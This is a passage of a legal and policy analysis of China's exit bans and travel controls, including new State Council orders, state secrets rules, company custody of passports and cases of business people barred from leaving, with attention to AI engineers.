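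Chen, Duan and Xie describe Article 4 of Order No. 841 as the part of the system that enforces such rules at the border. The law firm CMS similarly concludes in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) that the two orders together give an express legal basis for stopping people in technology-export cases. It expects deals with Chinese technology companies to take longer as a result.

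### Three travellers

Three invented people, all Chinese citizens working in AI, show how the old and new powers fit together.

Lin, an engineer, sent his employer's speech-recognition training code to a company in California without a licence. Zhao, a researcher who has broken no rule, wants to present a published paper at a conference in Vancouver. Wu leads a voice-assistant team and has just resigned to join a company in Singapore. None of them has access to state secrets, and all three answer questions about their trips truthfully.

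| Power | Lin (sent the code) | Zhao (conference) | Wu (job in Singapore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New: technology ground, Order No. 841 | Yes, if a ministry sees a possible danger | No | Only if Wu has already broken an export rule |
| New: staff transfers, Order No. 837 | Only if the transfer was part of an investment abroad | No | Only if Wu invests in the company or takes control of it |
| Old: national security item, Article 12(5) | Yes | Yes, if a ministry thinks she may endanger national security or interests | Yes, on the same condition |
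| Old: criminal or civil case, Article 12(2) and (3) | Yes, if the police name him as a suspect | No | Yes, if the former employer sues and a court orders a ban |

The new ground was written for cases like Lin's. He transferred speech recognition technology, which is in the catalogue, to a foreign company without a licence. The ministry would only have to find a possible danger to technological security. A ban wouldn't recover the code, but it would keep him from moving to California to help the company use it. He could still help by video call if he were willing to break the rules again.

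The new ground doesn't apply to Zhao because she has committed no violation. An officer might ask to see her invitation, and Article 3 obliges her to show it. The order doesn't require her to get permission for the trip, and Song and Guan are clear that her occupation and employer aren't enough to stop her. A ministry that wanted to keep her in China would have to use Article 12(5), as it could have done at any time since 2013.

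Wu's case is the hardest, and probably the one that matters most to an AI lab. Resigning is legal and so is working in Singapore. What Wu may teach the new employer next year could harm Chinese industry, but the technology ground requires a violation that has already happened. An official looking for one would probably check whether, during recruitment, Wu described the old team's methods in an interview or negotiated an agreement to transfer them before getting the preliminary approval that restricted technologies require. Emails could show whether either happened, and Article 3 gives officers a basis to ask for electronic data, at least when they are checking the reason for the trip.

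Wu's departure would look worse if Wu took four colleagues along. Song and Guan single out relocating a core team and moving to an overseas competitor as situations that need checking under several sets of rules at once.

If Wu does get to Singapore and then passes on restricted technology, Wu could face a ban on a visit home. The second ground in Article 4, illegal activity abroad, allows a ban of up to three years. The third ground has no stated limit, and a ministry that could use either might well prefer it.

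Wu's case suggests that the regulation hasn't fully stopped foreign companies from getting around export controls by hiring Chinese engineers. Asia Times quotes a pseudonymous columnist from Shandong who claims that it has. But the technology ground doesn't stop a clean resignation, and Order No. 837 restricts investors, not the foreign company making the offer. Article 12(5) could stop Wu, but it isn't new.

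### Reassurances and criticism

Lawyers and officials who defend the order make fairly modest claims for it. Song and Guan write that it does not create a completely new exit-approval regime or automatically extend restrictions to relatives' applications for foreign residence or nationality. The Cyberspace Administration's reassurance to ordinary travellers was similarly modest.

Most of this reading of Order No. 841 seems right, but Article 12(5) still covers people like Zhao.

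The order may also create an approval system indirectly, through employers. The commentary in the Shenzhen bulletin advises companies to set up approval before travel for staff who handle secrets or controlled technology, and to keep records of trips, training sessions and technical handovers, which they would need to defend themselves in an investigation. Song and Guan recommend graded checks before departure, with written records and clear limits on what the traveller may discuss, and they list AI research staff among those who deserve particular attention. A cautious company could easily turn this advice into a rule that nobody on the model team travels without signed approval, which would give the state much of the effect of prior approval without having to order it.

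Critics focus on how much discretion the order gives officials. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, argues that its terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP article. Shen, the Taiwanese official, says the rules "legalise" border practices that previously had no legal basis. That slightly overstates the change for mainland citizens, because Article 12(5) already provided a basis, though a very loose one. The stronger criticism is that the same ministry can decide that a violation took place, that it may be dangerous and that the person shouldn't be told why.

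On vagueness, Cheng Xiezhong, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Asia Times that the order at least names one of the many situations that might endanger national security. This is a reasonable argument for the technology ground, which is much more specific than the national security power Cheng places it under. But the argument doesn't justify the secrecy, since a ministry could tell someone like Lin which code he allegedly sent without revealing anything he doesn't already know.

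It is also unclear whether AI is the main target. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expect the clause to apply mostly to electric-vehicle batteries, solar panels and rare earths, where China already restricts exports and foreign companies have recruited experienced engineers. The catalogue's limited coverage of AI supports this view. Still, Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University told AFP that the rules "send a message" about leaks in sensitive areas. That message can influence AI engineers' plans even if no ministry ever applies the clause to them.

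### Reported use since September

Hamamoto looked for cases up to 6 November 2026 and found no report of anyone barred from leaving China under the new ground. Hamamoto also found no implementing rules from the Ministry of Commerce explaining how the ministry will use this ground.

Seven weeks is a short time, and a ban of this kind could easily stay out of the news because the traveller may think it wiser not to talk to reporters. Chong expects outsiders to learn how China applies the order only "after there are cases of implementation", but they would also need to hear about those cases.

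The authorities could already stop people in AI from leaving before the State Council published the order. CISTEC connects Article 4 with the exit ban on the chief executive of Manus, but the press reported that ban in March, four months before the order's publication.

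## Travel restrictions that need no exit ban

Most Chinese people who need permission to go abroad need it because they work for a government office, a state company or a public institution, not because they are under an exit ban. Their employer keeps their passport or decides on each trip. People whose jobs involve state secrets also need permission, even for a time after they resign. Engineers at private AI labs are not public employees, and most have probably never handled a state secret, so it isn't obvious what entitles a lab to collect their passports.

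### Officials, state managers and teachers

A public employer typically registers its officials with the exit and entry department of the police, keeps their personal passports, and returns them for trips it has approved. For example, under its 2019 rules on private travel, the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, a state research institute, registers officials of division rank and above, the heads of companies it controls, retired senior officials and secret-bearing staff. It also registers anyone whose work involves national security, state assets or "industry secrets".

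Registered staff may normally take one private trip a year, and everyone else two. The limit rises to three in special cases, such as when a close relative is working or studying abroad on a state posting. Trips are permitted for seeing family or friends, medical treatment, tourism, and dealing with an inheritance or property, but not for job interviews. The academy generally refuses private trips by its core secret-bearing staff.

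Officials can't easily evade passport custody by reporting a passport lost and applying for another, because the application requires a statement from their employer.

Who counts as an official is less clear. Song and Guan use the definition in the Supervision Law, which covers civil servants, managers of state-owned enterprises, and people in management roles at public schools, research institutes and hospitals. The definition depends on a person's actual job rather than the type of organisation. Ordinary schoolteachers don't fit it easily, but they are the best-documented example of the system's spread. Domino Theory (2024) summarises a Financial Times investigation from that October, based on interviews with public sector workers and notices from education bureaus in half a dozen cities. Local officials decide who may travel under what the notices call "personal travel abroad management".

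The notices are better evidence than anonymous interviews alone because they are official documents. They cover only six cities, so they don't establish how common the practice is nationally, though Human Rights Watch also found it at universities and hospitals. An AI professor at a public university may therefore already need permission for a holiday abroad, under rules unrelated to AI.

The state can also restrict travel when people apply for a passport. Before 2002, applicants went through a "political examination". The police then began issuing passports on demand in most of the country, but never in Tibet or Xinjiang, where the authorities confiscated existing passports in 2016. Human Rights Watch found that in recent years police have again imposed extra requirements on people registered in dozens of places that officials associate with online fraud or illegal emigration, including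 Fuqing in Fujian province. Applicants may need bank statements, employment contracts and the approval of several police and Party offices, and some have given up. The requirements appear to apply for years after people move their household registration to another province, so an engineer in Beijing could face them because of where she grew up.

### Staff who handle state secrets

The State Secrets Law applies to companies as well as ministries. The legislature revised it in February 2024 but kept the original, broad definition of a state secret (Ross, 2024, *China Revised the State Secrets Law*). The previous text already included "secret matters in science and technology" (English version from Asia Society, 2010).

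Whether the travel rules apply to someone depends on their post. The State Council's implementing regulations for the law (Order No. 786, in force since September 2024) require employers to decide which posts involve state secrets and to vet candidates before they start. The police and state security organs can help with the vetting, and nobody who fails it may take the post. Those who pass receive secrecy training and sign a pledge. The law classifies them as core, important or general secret-bearing staff, according to how deeply their work involves secrets.

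All three classes need approval to go abroad. Under Article 45 of the law, the authorities must refuse a trip if they believe it will harm national security or cause major loss to national interests. This threshold is higher than the one in Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which requires only a possible danger. The traveller's personnel department and secrecy office give their opinions, and the body with authority over the person's appointment or foreign travel decides. Travellers get training before they leave and must report on what happens abroad. NPC Observer (2024), a website that follows China's legislature, shows the old and new versions of the law side by side.

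In practice an employer can be much stricter than Article 45, which allows a trip to be approved unless someone finds that it would do harm. The surveying academy, for example, generally refuses trips by core staff. Shandong's courts have a border code for secret-bearing staff, which suggests that officials can also enter these employees' names in the border system.

Approval doesn't end when the person resigns. The employer takes back documents and devices, cancels access to secret systems and sets a waiting period. The 2010 law restricted only the jobs that a person could take during this period. The 2024 revision added going abroad, in Article 46. Xie Decheng, a law professor in Xi'an, gives the lengths in *涉密型雇员流动的法律规制* (2021), an article on the movement of employees who know secrets:

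- core staff wait two to three years
- important staff wait one to two years
- general staff wait six months.

The employer chooses the length within these ranges. Xie objects that a company can pick the longest period to protect its own commercial secrets while citing state secrets as the reason. It was also unclear whether an employee who disputed the period should sue the company or the secrecy authority.

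In one of Xie's cases, a private company hired a rocket engineer named Zhang from a state institute in Xi'an in 2018, raising his pay from 120,000 yuan a year to about a million. The institute said Zhang was an important secret-bearing employee with a two-year waiting period, and asked a labour arbitration commission to order him back to serve it there. Xie thinks the institute was wrong to believe that people must spend the waiting period with their old employer. The institute's position was also weak because Zhang had already left when it asked for help.

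Xie complained that people in a waiting period got no compensation, unlike those under a non-compete agreement. The 2024 law now provides for benefits or compensation for staff whose rights are restricted for secrecy reasons, but it leaves the amount to other rules. The amount would matter a lot to an AI researcher with a foreign job offer of several million yuan a year.

### How a private lab could come under the secrecy rules

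Xie writes that staff at private companies mostly handle commercial secrets, but sometimes handle state secrets too. A lab's researchers could become secret-bearing staff in two ways.

The simpler case is a government contract. If a lab agrees to adapt its language model for a military research institute, the institute must determine the level of secrecy and sign a confidentiality agreement with the lab. Under Order No. 786, the lab must have existed in China for at least a year and must not have had a leak in the past year, and the people who do the secret work must normally be Chinese citizens. If the work counts as weapons research, the lab also needs a formal secrecy qualification. The engineers on the project would need approval to travel, while colleagues who worked only on the public chatbot would not. But if an engineer later writes a design document for the chatbot that elaborates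 on something from the secret project, that document also becomes secret, and the jobs of the people who use it may be classified as secret too.

The other way is for the lab's own research to become a state secret. Under the secrecy administration's rules on classification (2025), all classification is based on official lists, which the administration draws up alone or with the relevant ministries. Each list names specific items, their level of secrecy, how long they stay secret and who may know them. If a list included training methods for large models, a lab that handled state secrets would have to classify its own methods.

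Order No. 786 also covers material that meets the legal definition of a state secret but is on no list. The organisation must assign a provisional level, protect the material and report it within ten working days. The secrecy authority then has ten working days to decide. A training method could therefore go from ordinary company know-how to a state secret in about a month.

Classifying a lab's work as secret to stop a few dozen people from travelling would seriously disrupt the lab. It could no longer discuss the secret work in published papers or share it with foreign staff, and it could not connect the computers involved to the internet without approved protection. Under the 2025 rules, officials should also classify as little as possible and be precise about what is secret. Classification would make more sense for a single technique or dataset than for a whole lab that gives away its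 models.

The reasons that companies reportedly give their staff are much looser than these procedures. *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, a Next Web article relaying Bloomberg's reporting from May 2026, describes employers asking leading engineers for their passports because their work could give them access to information that may count as a state or commercial secret. Access to state secrets brings a legal duty to get approval for travel, but access to commercial secrets brings only the duties in the employment contract and ordinary commercial law. The possibility of seeing a state secret in the future also doesn't make someone secret-bearing staff, because the employer must first designate the post, vet the person and obtain a signed pledge. An engineer who has been through none of these steps has good grounds to ask which rule the company is applying.

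### Whether a company may hold passports

A private company that keeps an employee's passport against the employee's will is probably breaking the law. Article 2 of the Passport Law forbids any organisation or individual to "illegally hold or detain any passport", as translated in *Passport Law of the People's Republic of China* (2006) from the CECC, a US congressional commission on China. The law allows certain bodies to seize passports, but employers are not among them.

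Article 9 of the Labour Contract Law also forbids employers to keep a worker's identity card or other documents when recruiting, and Article 84 requires the labour authorities to order their return. The ban seems to cover passports taken after hiring too, because it exists to stop employers from using documents to tie people to a job, and taking a passport later has the same effect. A company could still argue that Article 9 covers only the moment of hiring.

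Companies have three better arguments, the first of which is consent. The Passport Law bans only *illegal* holding, and an employee may ask a company to keep a passport, as when a travel department arranges visas. But that consent holds only while the employee can have the passport back on request, not once the company makes its return depend on approval of the trip. It is also hard to know how freely employees agree when their employer asks, perhaps with an official's backing.

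Companies can also protect themselves with confidentiality agreements. The Labour Contract Law lets them bind staff to secrecy and bar senior or technical staff from joining competitors for up to two years, in return for pay. It doesn't mention passports. Xie found that court cases over commercial secrets and departing staff rose from 25 in 2010 to 2,518 in 2019, and describes three former Huawei engineers who went to prison for two to three years after taking technical files to a competitor. These legal remedies weaken the argument that a company needs to hold passports to protect itself, but they work only after a leak and are of little use against someone who has settled in California.

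The strongest argument for a company keeping an employee's passport is its duty under the State Secrets Law. If an engineer really is secret-bearing, the company must make sure that she doesn't travel without approval, and keeping her passport is an obvious way to do that. Yet the articles on secret-bearing staff in the law and in Order No. 786 require approval but don't mention custody of passports. Public bodies fill that gap with internal rules like the surveying academy's. A private company's internal rules probably can't do the same, because they can't override a national statute.

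The Next Web describes these restrictions as sometimes company policy and sometimes government guidance, with little difference in practice. The legal difference is large, because an employee can complain to the labour bureau about company policy, but if a ministry ordered the restriction, the dispute is really with the ministry, which may have put nothing in writing. The ambiguity helps both the company and the ministry, since each can refer complaints to the other.

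#### What an employee risks by refusing

An employee of a private lab who has no access to state secrets does not commit an offence under any of these laws by refusing to hand over a passport. The company also cannot charge a contractual penalty, because the Labour Contract Law allows one only for breaking a training or non-compete agreement. It could dismiss the employee for seriously breaching company rules. If an arbitrator found the dismissal unlawful, the employee could ask for the job back or for double severance, roughly two months' pay for each year of service. But for high earners, the law caps the monthly pay used in that calculation at three times the local average wage, so a well-paid researcher with two years at a lab would get very little compared with the shares she might lose.

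Short of dismissing an engineer who refuses, a manager can take her off the main model or leave her out of the next share grant. Refusing could also draw the attention of a State Council department, which might question her travel plans and could impose an exit ban under Article 12(5).

Someone who has already handed in a passport and wants it back is in a weaker position. The Passport Law bans illegally holding another person's passport but sets no penalty for it, so a successful complaint would most likely lead only to an order to return the document. Reporting the passport lost to get a replacement would be a false statement, and anyone who obtains a passport by deception faces a fine of 2,000 to 5,000 yuan and the loss of the new passport.

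Secret-bearing staff face heavier consequences. The secrecy authority can recommend moving them out of their posts for serious violations. If they leave their jobs without permission, the employer must report them, and the authority and other departments then take unspecified "measures". Public officials face discipline at work, and Song and Guan mention liability for unlawfully keeping documents that the employer should hold.

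### Rare-earth specialists as a precedent

China tried similar controls on rare-earth specialists a year before the reports about travel approval for AI staff. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. China dominates the difficult work of separating them, and much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge of how to run a plant so that the product is pure enough.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 June 2025 that the Ministry of Commerce had asked rare-earth companies for lists of their technical experts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Rare Earth Controls... Collecting Even Technicians' Personal Information*. TipRanks' *China asks rare-earth companies for information on experts, WSJ reports* adds that the lists were to include each person's expertise, education, research background and personal details. The ministry wanted to catalogue Chinese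 citizens with rare-earth expertise and make sure they did not reveal secrets abroad. One unnamed source told the Journal that some experts had to hand in their passports to their companies or local authorities. This claim is weaker than the report about the lists, which more than one source described.

Authorities in parts of the country have since tried further measures, according to Asia Times. Under these measures, specialists cannot work for similar companies overseas for three years after leaving their jobs. Relatives of core staff must apply well in advance to travel abroad, and employees in key posts must tell the Party organisation about their children's plans to study abroad. Companies also put digital watermarks in documents sent from internal networks, and the watermarks set off an alert if the documents appear overseas.

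A company couldn't impose the three-year bar by contract, because non-compete agreements are limited to two years. Three years is the longest waiting period for core secret-bearing staff, so the authorities may be treating these specialists as people who know state secrets. That is plausible for rare earths. In April 2026 the Ministry of State Security described the case of Cheng, a manager at a rare-earth company, whom a court sentenced to eleven and a half years for leaking state secrets to an employee of a foreign metals company. Cheng had received about $510,000 towards living costs for his wife and daughter abroad, which may help explain the authorities' interest in where specialists' children study.

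The measures for rare-earth experts resemble what the press has reported about AI: officials pick out individuals for what they know, collect their passports and require their families to get approval too. A list of experts is also the natural first step for any ministry that wants to control a few hundred people in an industry of many thousands. But state-owned companies produce much of China's rare earths, and their managers, unlike AI engineers at private companies, were already subject to the rules for public officials. Export controls also cover rare-earth separation much more clearly than model training, so officials have a firmer legal basis for restricting rare-earth experts.

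It is hard to tell whether the measures worked. Observers cited by Asia Times thought they fell short because the authorities could stop someone only during a criminal investigation, and because people who had retired or resigned did not have to explain their trips. The first criticism was wrong about the law, since Article 12(5) has never required a criminal investigation for an exit ban. But if the people running the controls believed the same thing, the new powers in Order No. 841 make more sense as a response. The second criticism was fair for people outside a waiting period. It shows how much the rare-earth controls depended on the employer, because holding an employee's passport worked only until the employee resigned and asked for it back.

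### The right to leave one's country

The main objection in principle to all these controls is that everyone has a right to leave their country. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, guarantees this right. A state may restrict it only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose but isn't bound by Article 12 as ratifying states are. Human Rights Watch also relies on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which it regards as reflecting customary law that binds every state.

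In 1999, the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, stated in General Comment No. 27 that a country does not meet the test if it stops people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. A restriction must be necessary in the individual case, proportionate, and the least intrusive way of achieving its aim. Human Rights Watch adds that a government must explain specifically how letting the person leave would threaten national security.

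The European Court of Human Rights has applied similar principles to two Russians. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the authorities had refused a passport to a former employee of a state rocket design bureau who wanted to visit his sick father abroad. In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), they had imposed a five-year ban on foreign travel on a retired officer who had served at the Baikonur space launch site, although his mother lived in Ukraine. The court found a violation both times. It reasoned that someone could betray a secret in many ways without going abroad, so a general ban on private travel did little to protect it. China is not a party to the European convention, so these judgments can be used there only as arguments.

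Some of China's controls come closer to meeting these standards than others. The State Secrets Law requires a test of harm for each trip, limits the waiting period, and now provides for compensation. An official who applied it honestly and gave a reason for each refusal could come fairly close to meeting the committee's standards. The surveying academy's near-automatic refusal for core staff would fail for the same reason that Russia lost. When a private company holds passports without statutory authority, the restriction fails whether or not it is necessary, because it isn't provided by law.

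Defenders of the restrictions can cite national security, for which the covenant allows limits on travel. Other governments also control the travel of people who know secrets. In the United States, people with security clearances generally have to report private foreign trips and get approval in advance. They accept this when they take the job, as Chinese secret-bearing staff do when they sign the pledge. But an American who travels without approval can still board the plane, though they normally risk losing their clearance and job. And an engineer who joined a private company to build a chatbot hasn't agreed to any such condition.

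A better version of the reply concerns tacit knowledge, such as the ability to rescue a failing training run. A rival lab might need months of daily work alongside an engineer to acquire that ability, so the European court's reasoning applies less well to it than to a missile drawing, which a spy can photograph and send from home. Stopping the engineer from moving abroad protects tacit knowledge far better than it protects a document, though remote work weakens the protection.

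This makes a travel restriction more effective but also harder to justify. Much of what the engineer knows is her own skill, which no official has classified and which she will use for the rest of her career. Xie rejects the idea that employers may restrict former staff simply to protect their investment in people, because it treats workers' abilities as company property. The same objection applies when the state claims those abilities. A waiting period makes sense for a secret that goes out of date, but if she is kept in China because she is good at her job, it is hard to say when the restriction should end.

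## Exit bans on business figures

Chinese courts have barred tens of thousands of debtors from leaving the country. The authorities have also kept a much smaller number of executives and financiers in China to question them, get a company's debts settled or put pressure on a relative. Before 2026, officials were almost never known to use an exit ban to keep someone's skills in the country.

### How many people are under a ban

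Chinese courts barred 34,000 defaulting debtors from leaving the country in the three years to 2018, or roughly 11,000 a year, according to a Chinese judicial report that the rights group Safeguard Defenders cites in *Trapped*, its 2023 report on exit bans. Pomfret and Woo add in *China's exit bans multiply as political control tightens under Xi*, a Reuters article about the group's findings, that this was 55% more than in the previous three years. This is the firmest number because an official count of court decisions is probably reliable for the cases it covers, but it leaves out later years and everyone whom the police, the tax authorities or a ministry stopped.

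Reuters searched the Supreme People's Court's database for cases that mention exit bans and found that the number rose eightfold between 2016 and 2022. This isn't a count of bans, because a judgment may mention a request that the judge refused, and one debtor can appear in several judgments. Chinese courts also changed how many judgments they put online during those years, which could explain part of the rise. In July 2025 the Financial Times also reported court data showing that the number of people facing travel restrictions had grown every year since 2018, according to OODA Loop's *'Pervasive sense of fear'*. Those data cover only some of the bans that courts issue.

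Most of the cases Reuters found were civil, and none involved a foreigner or a national security matter. The lack of national security cases is weak evidence that ministries don't use their national security power, because a ministry's decision would appear in the database only if the person sued and the court published the result.

Safeguard Defenders estimates that "tens of thousands" of Chinese people are under a ban at any one time, according to a longer version of the Reuters article in The Jakarta Post (2023). The debtor figures make this estimate plausible. If courts add 11,000 debtors a year and a ban lasts until the debtor pays, debtors alone could reach that level within a couple of years.

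Foreigners are a tiny share of the total. *Exit Ban Risk When Doing Business in China*, by the business professors Carr and Wroldsen, identifies at least 128 cases of foreigners under exit bans between 1995 and 2019, including 29 Americans and 44 Canadians. In the late 2010s, Chinese courts barred more than 128 debtors from leaving in an average week. To find the foreign cases, Carr and Wroldsen searched the English and Chinese press and sent freedom of information requests to the governments of the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Australia and Canada.

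Carr and Wroldsen were studying business disputes, but they could confirm such a dispute in only about a third of the 128 cases. Several governments sent them totals without reasons. Canada's number may be high simply because its officials kept better records or released more of them.

More recent figures for Americans suggest that the study missed many bans. According to NextShark's *Chinese Americans banned from leaving China*, John Kamm, founder of the Dui Hua Foundation, which follows such cases, told the Washington Post in July 2025 that at least 30 bans on Americans were active and that the number was rising every month. The State Department's figure was "several dozen", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China Bars US Citizen, a Commerce Department Employee, From Leaving*. About as many Americans were under a ban in a single month as Carr and Wroldsen had found in 25 years.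 Either bans on Americans have become much more common or most of the earlier ones stayed hidden, and probably both.

Taiwan's government publishes the most frequent count, but the figure isn't specific to exit bans. By late August 2026 the government had recorded 426 Taiwanese who had run into trouble in China since the start of 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Of these, 160 were missing, 36 had been detained for questioning, and 230 probably faced some restriction on their movement. A month earlier, Focus Taiwan's *402 Taiwanese reported missing, questioned or detained in China* had described this last group, then 216 people, as "detained", so many of them may be in custody. Fraud cases accounted for 134 of the 216, other crimes for 58, religious activity for 23 and national security for one. The government had no category for technology, although an earlier breakdown in Focus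 Taiwan's *132 Taiwanese restricted in China since 2024, 70% tied to fraud* (2025) included 25 miscellaneous incidents, which could have involved technology.

#### A list of names

The *Real-Name Report on Border Control Cases involving Citizens in China* (2025), by Alliance for Citizens' Rights, a group founded that year, has 63 entries naming people who, according to the group, were still unable to leave in December 2025. The group drew on public sources and contact with the people concerned, their families or friends. Most are lawyers, activists and writers, whom the authorities apparently want to keep from speaking or organising abroad. Only a handful have business occupations. The list is also partly out of date, since it includes Chenyue Mao, a Wells Fargo banker who had gone home three months earlier.

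The list does show that officials use the national security item in Article 12. In at least eight of the 63 entries, officers or police told the person or a relative that their departure would endanger national security. In March 2025 Li Wenzu, the wife of a human rights lawyer, tried to fly from Wuhan to Thailand with her 12-year-old son. After about 20 minutes, three police officers took them to a small room, where one told her that the competent authorities of the State Council had decided she could not leave because her exit would endanger national security and interests, which is almost word for word what the law says.

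The Alliance concludes that all 63 bans lack a clear legal basis. That seems too strong for Li's case, because the officer cited a real legal power. But she received no facts to explain why a holiday-length trip to Thailand was dangerous.

#### Why nobody has a total

No law requires the many bodies that can impose bans to publish a combined figure. The border database presumably contains one, since passport control has to be told of every ban. Reuters asked the Ministry of Public Security how many people were under a ban but got no reply.

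Outsiders can't easily estimate the total by counting individual cases either. Someone who never tries to travel may never find out about a ban. Carr and Wroldsen think most foreigners who do find out keep quiet for fear of making things worse with the authorities or a business partner. Wroldsen later wrote, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Contract Disputes in China Can Lead to Hostage-Taking and Exit Bans* (2024), that he and two colleagues had documented over 100 business exit bans and hostage situations, "a mere fraction of the total", though nobody knows what fraction. The cases that become public probably skew toward bans that last for years, because families have time to go to the press, and a ban that ends in three weeks may never be reported.

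### Five business people

The table gives the main facts of five cases, which are among the better known.

| Person | Reason given or reported | How the person found out | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard O'Halloran, Irish aircraft-leasing executive | Money that his company's Chinese owner had raised illegally from investors | Officers stopped him on his way home | February 2019 to January 2022 | He flew home after long talks between Dublin and Beijing |
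| Charles Wang Zhonghe, head of Chinese investment banking at the Japanese bank Nomura | A link to an investigation of another banker | Unclear | Unknown. The press reported the ban in September 2023 | Apparently never reported |
| Michael Chan, executive at the US consultancy Kroll | Help with an investigation of somebody else | Unclear | Unknown. The press reported the ban in September 2023 | Apparently never reported |
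| Chenyue Mao, managing director at the US bank Wells Fargo | Involvement in a criminal case | Unclear | Several months in 2025 | She returned to the US after talks between the two governments |
| Wang Gongquan, Chinese venture capitalist | Danger to national security | Officers stopped him at Beijing's airport in February 2025, though the restriction dates from 2020 | Since January 2020 | Still in force in December 2025, according to the Alliance |

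Authorities use exit bans on business people mainly to keep a witness or suspect available, to collect a debt, or to put pressure on a company or a relative. A fourth purpose, the one that would apply to AI researchers, is to keep know-how in the country. Wang Gongquan's case fits none of these well. Police detained him in 2013 after he supported the legal activist Xu Zhiyong, and officials probably restrict his travel for the same reason they restrict that of the lawyers on the Alliance's list. His two-sentence entry is the only one for a Chinese founder or financier on the list that gives both dates and a stated reason.

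### Witnesses and suspects

The Nomura and Kroll cases became public within days of each other. China Economic Review's *Nomura banker banned from leaving mainland China* cites a Financial Times report linking Wang Zhonghe's ban to the long investigation of Bao Fan, China's best-known technology dealmaker. The ban related to Wang's earlier career at the state-owned bank ICBC, according to The Standard's *Senior Nomura banker barred from leaving China reports FT*. Wang was not detained and could travel within the mainland.

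All of these details about the Nomura banker's exit ban came from unnamed people. But *China bans senior Nomura banker from leaving mainland* (Free Malaysia Today, 2023) reports that two other sources independently told Reuters about the ban, so more than one newsroom had sources for it. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman said he was not aware of the case (The Japan Times, 2023).

Chan was helping with an investigation that went back several years and targeted neither him nor Kroll, according to people quoted in a Wall Street Journal report that Semafor summarised. He too could move freely around the mainland. He held a Hong Kong passport, which the city issues only to Chinese citizens, so the authorities could treat him as a Chinese citizen rather than a foreigner.

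Business figures seem to be common targets of exit bans. The lawyer James Zimmerman told ABC 17 News that the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency has used the bans to make foreigners help with investigations of officials and state-owned companies. Staff at due-diligence firms, which check companies' backgrounds for investors, are also at risk. In 2023, the authorities raided the Beijing office of the US due-diligence firm Mintz and detained five local employees. They then stopped a Singaporean executive of the firm from leaving China, according to three people who spoke to Reuters.

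A spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publicly explained Mao's exit ban, saying that Mao was involved in a criminal case and had "an obligation to cooperate with the investigation" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 21, 2025*, 2025). "Involved" could describe a suspect or a witness, and the difference matters because Mao is a US citizen and Article 28 does not list foreigners who are only witnesses.

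Bans of this kind come closest to using travel restrictions to obtain information. An investigator needs a banker to answer questions about past deals, perhaps for a few days, and can check the answers against bank records. The banker has good reason to cooperate because the ban should end when the case does. A state that wanted an engineer from an AI lab to teach what she knows would find her teaching harder to check, and if her usefulness was the reason for the ban, cooperating might prolong it.

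### Debts

O'Halloran's ban shows that the authorities can hold a company director responsible for money someone else raised illegally. He was a director of the Irish arm of a Chinese aircraft-leasing company, whose owner went to prison in China for illegal fundraising. O'Halloran went to Shanghai in early 2019 to help resolve the company's legal problems. The authorities did not charge him with a crime, but they wanted the investors' money back. Much of the company's value was in an airliner outside China, so they held O'Halloran, who was within their reach. He spent almost three years in China, away from his wife and four children.

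Creditors usually start the process. In Wroldsen's account, a Chinese company in an ordinary contract dispute asks a court for the ban without the foreign executive's knowledge. Carr and Wroldsen found that all but a few of the targets were senior executives. The exceptions give some support to companies' fear that courts interpret "responsible person" loosely. Most bans were in the biggest cities and along the coast, where most foreign business is.

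Courts and police generally followed the proper procedure in the business cases that Carr and Wroldsen could examine. This counts against the common belief that local officials simply do favours for local firms. But the finding rests on perhaps 40 cases, and a government file or newspaper article might not reveal a favour.

Some creditors bypass the courts and lock an executive in a hotel or conference room until the company pays. This is illegal in China, but according to Wroldsen, the police often treat it as a private dispute over money.

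There is a reasonable case for exit bans on debtors. A debtor who moves abroad can put themselves and their money out of a Chinese court's reach, and suing them again in another country is slow and expensive. But Pomfret and Woo point out that the United States and the European Union generally manage without such bans in civil cases. The case is also much stronger for banning someone who personally owes the money than for banning an employee like O'Halloran.

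### Pressure on companies and relatives

In 2018 Chinese authorities stopped Victor and Cynthia Liu, American siblings aged 19 and 27, from leaving the country. The aim was to make their father, Liu Changming, a fugitive wanted in China for financial crimes, return. He did not, and the siblings went home three years later. Daniel Hsu, another American, was under an exit ban from 2017 to 2021. Song notes that US officials described all three as victims of coercion, since nobody had charged them with an offence. China's Foreign Ministry said in 2018 that the Lius were Chinese citizens suspected of economic crimes.

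If the ban on the Lius was meant to bring their father home, it failed. The case may not be typical, because few parents would leave their children in that position for three years, and bans that worked quickly would be less likely to make the news.

Employees can stand in for a company in the same way. Wang Xiangwei, a former editor-in-chief of the South China Morning Post, writes in *How exit bans are harming China's push to welcome foreign business* that people sometimes can't leave just because they "work for the wrong people". According to the Wikipedia article *Exit bans in China*, since 2026 the authorities have also been able to stop foreigners from leaving if they suspect them of moving supply chains out of China. If so, the law now allows them to keep an employee in the country over a decision made by head office.

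A Chinese AI company that wanted to move abroad would be vulnerable to the same tactic. Barring one or two of the founders, or their parents, from leaving China might well be enough to make the founders give up the plan.

### Getting a ban lifted

Foreigners' bans often end through diplomacy. Hsu went home shortly before a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2021. Mao's release followed negotiations between US and Chinese officials, according to two people who spoke to Reuters in an article that the Malay Mail (2025) carried. It came as the two governments agreed in Madrid to put TikTok under US-controlled ownership. Nobody has confirmed a connection, and it isn't clear that her case came up there. Wells Fargo did confirm that she was back, according to Particle.news' *Wells Fargo Executive Chenyue Mao Returns to U.S.*

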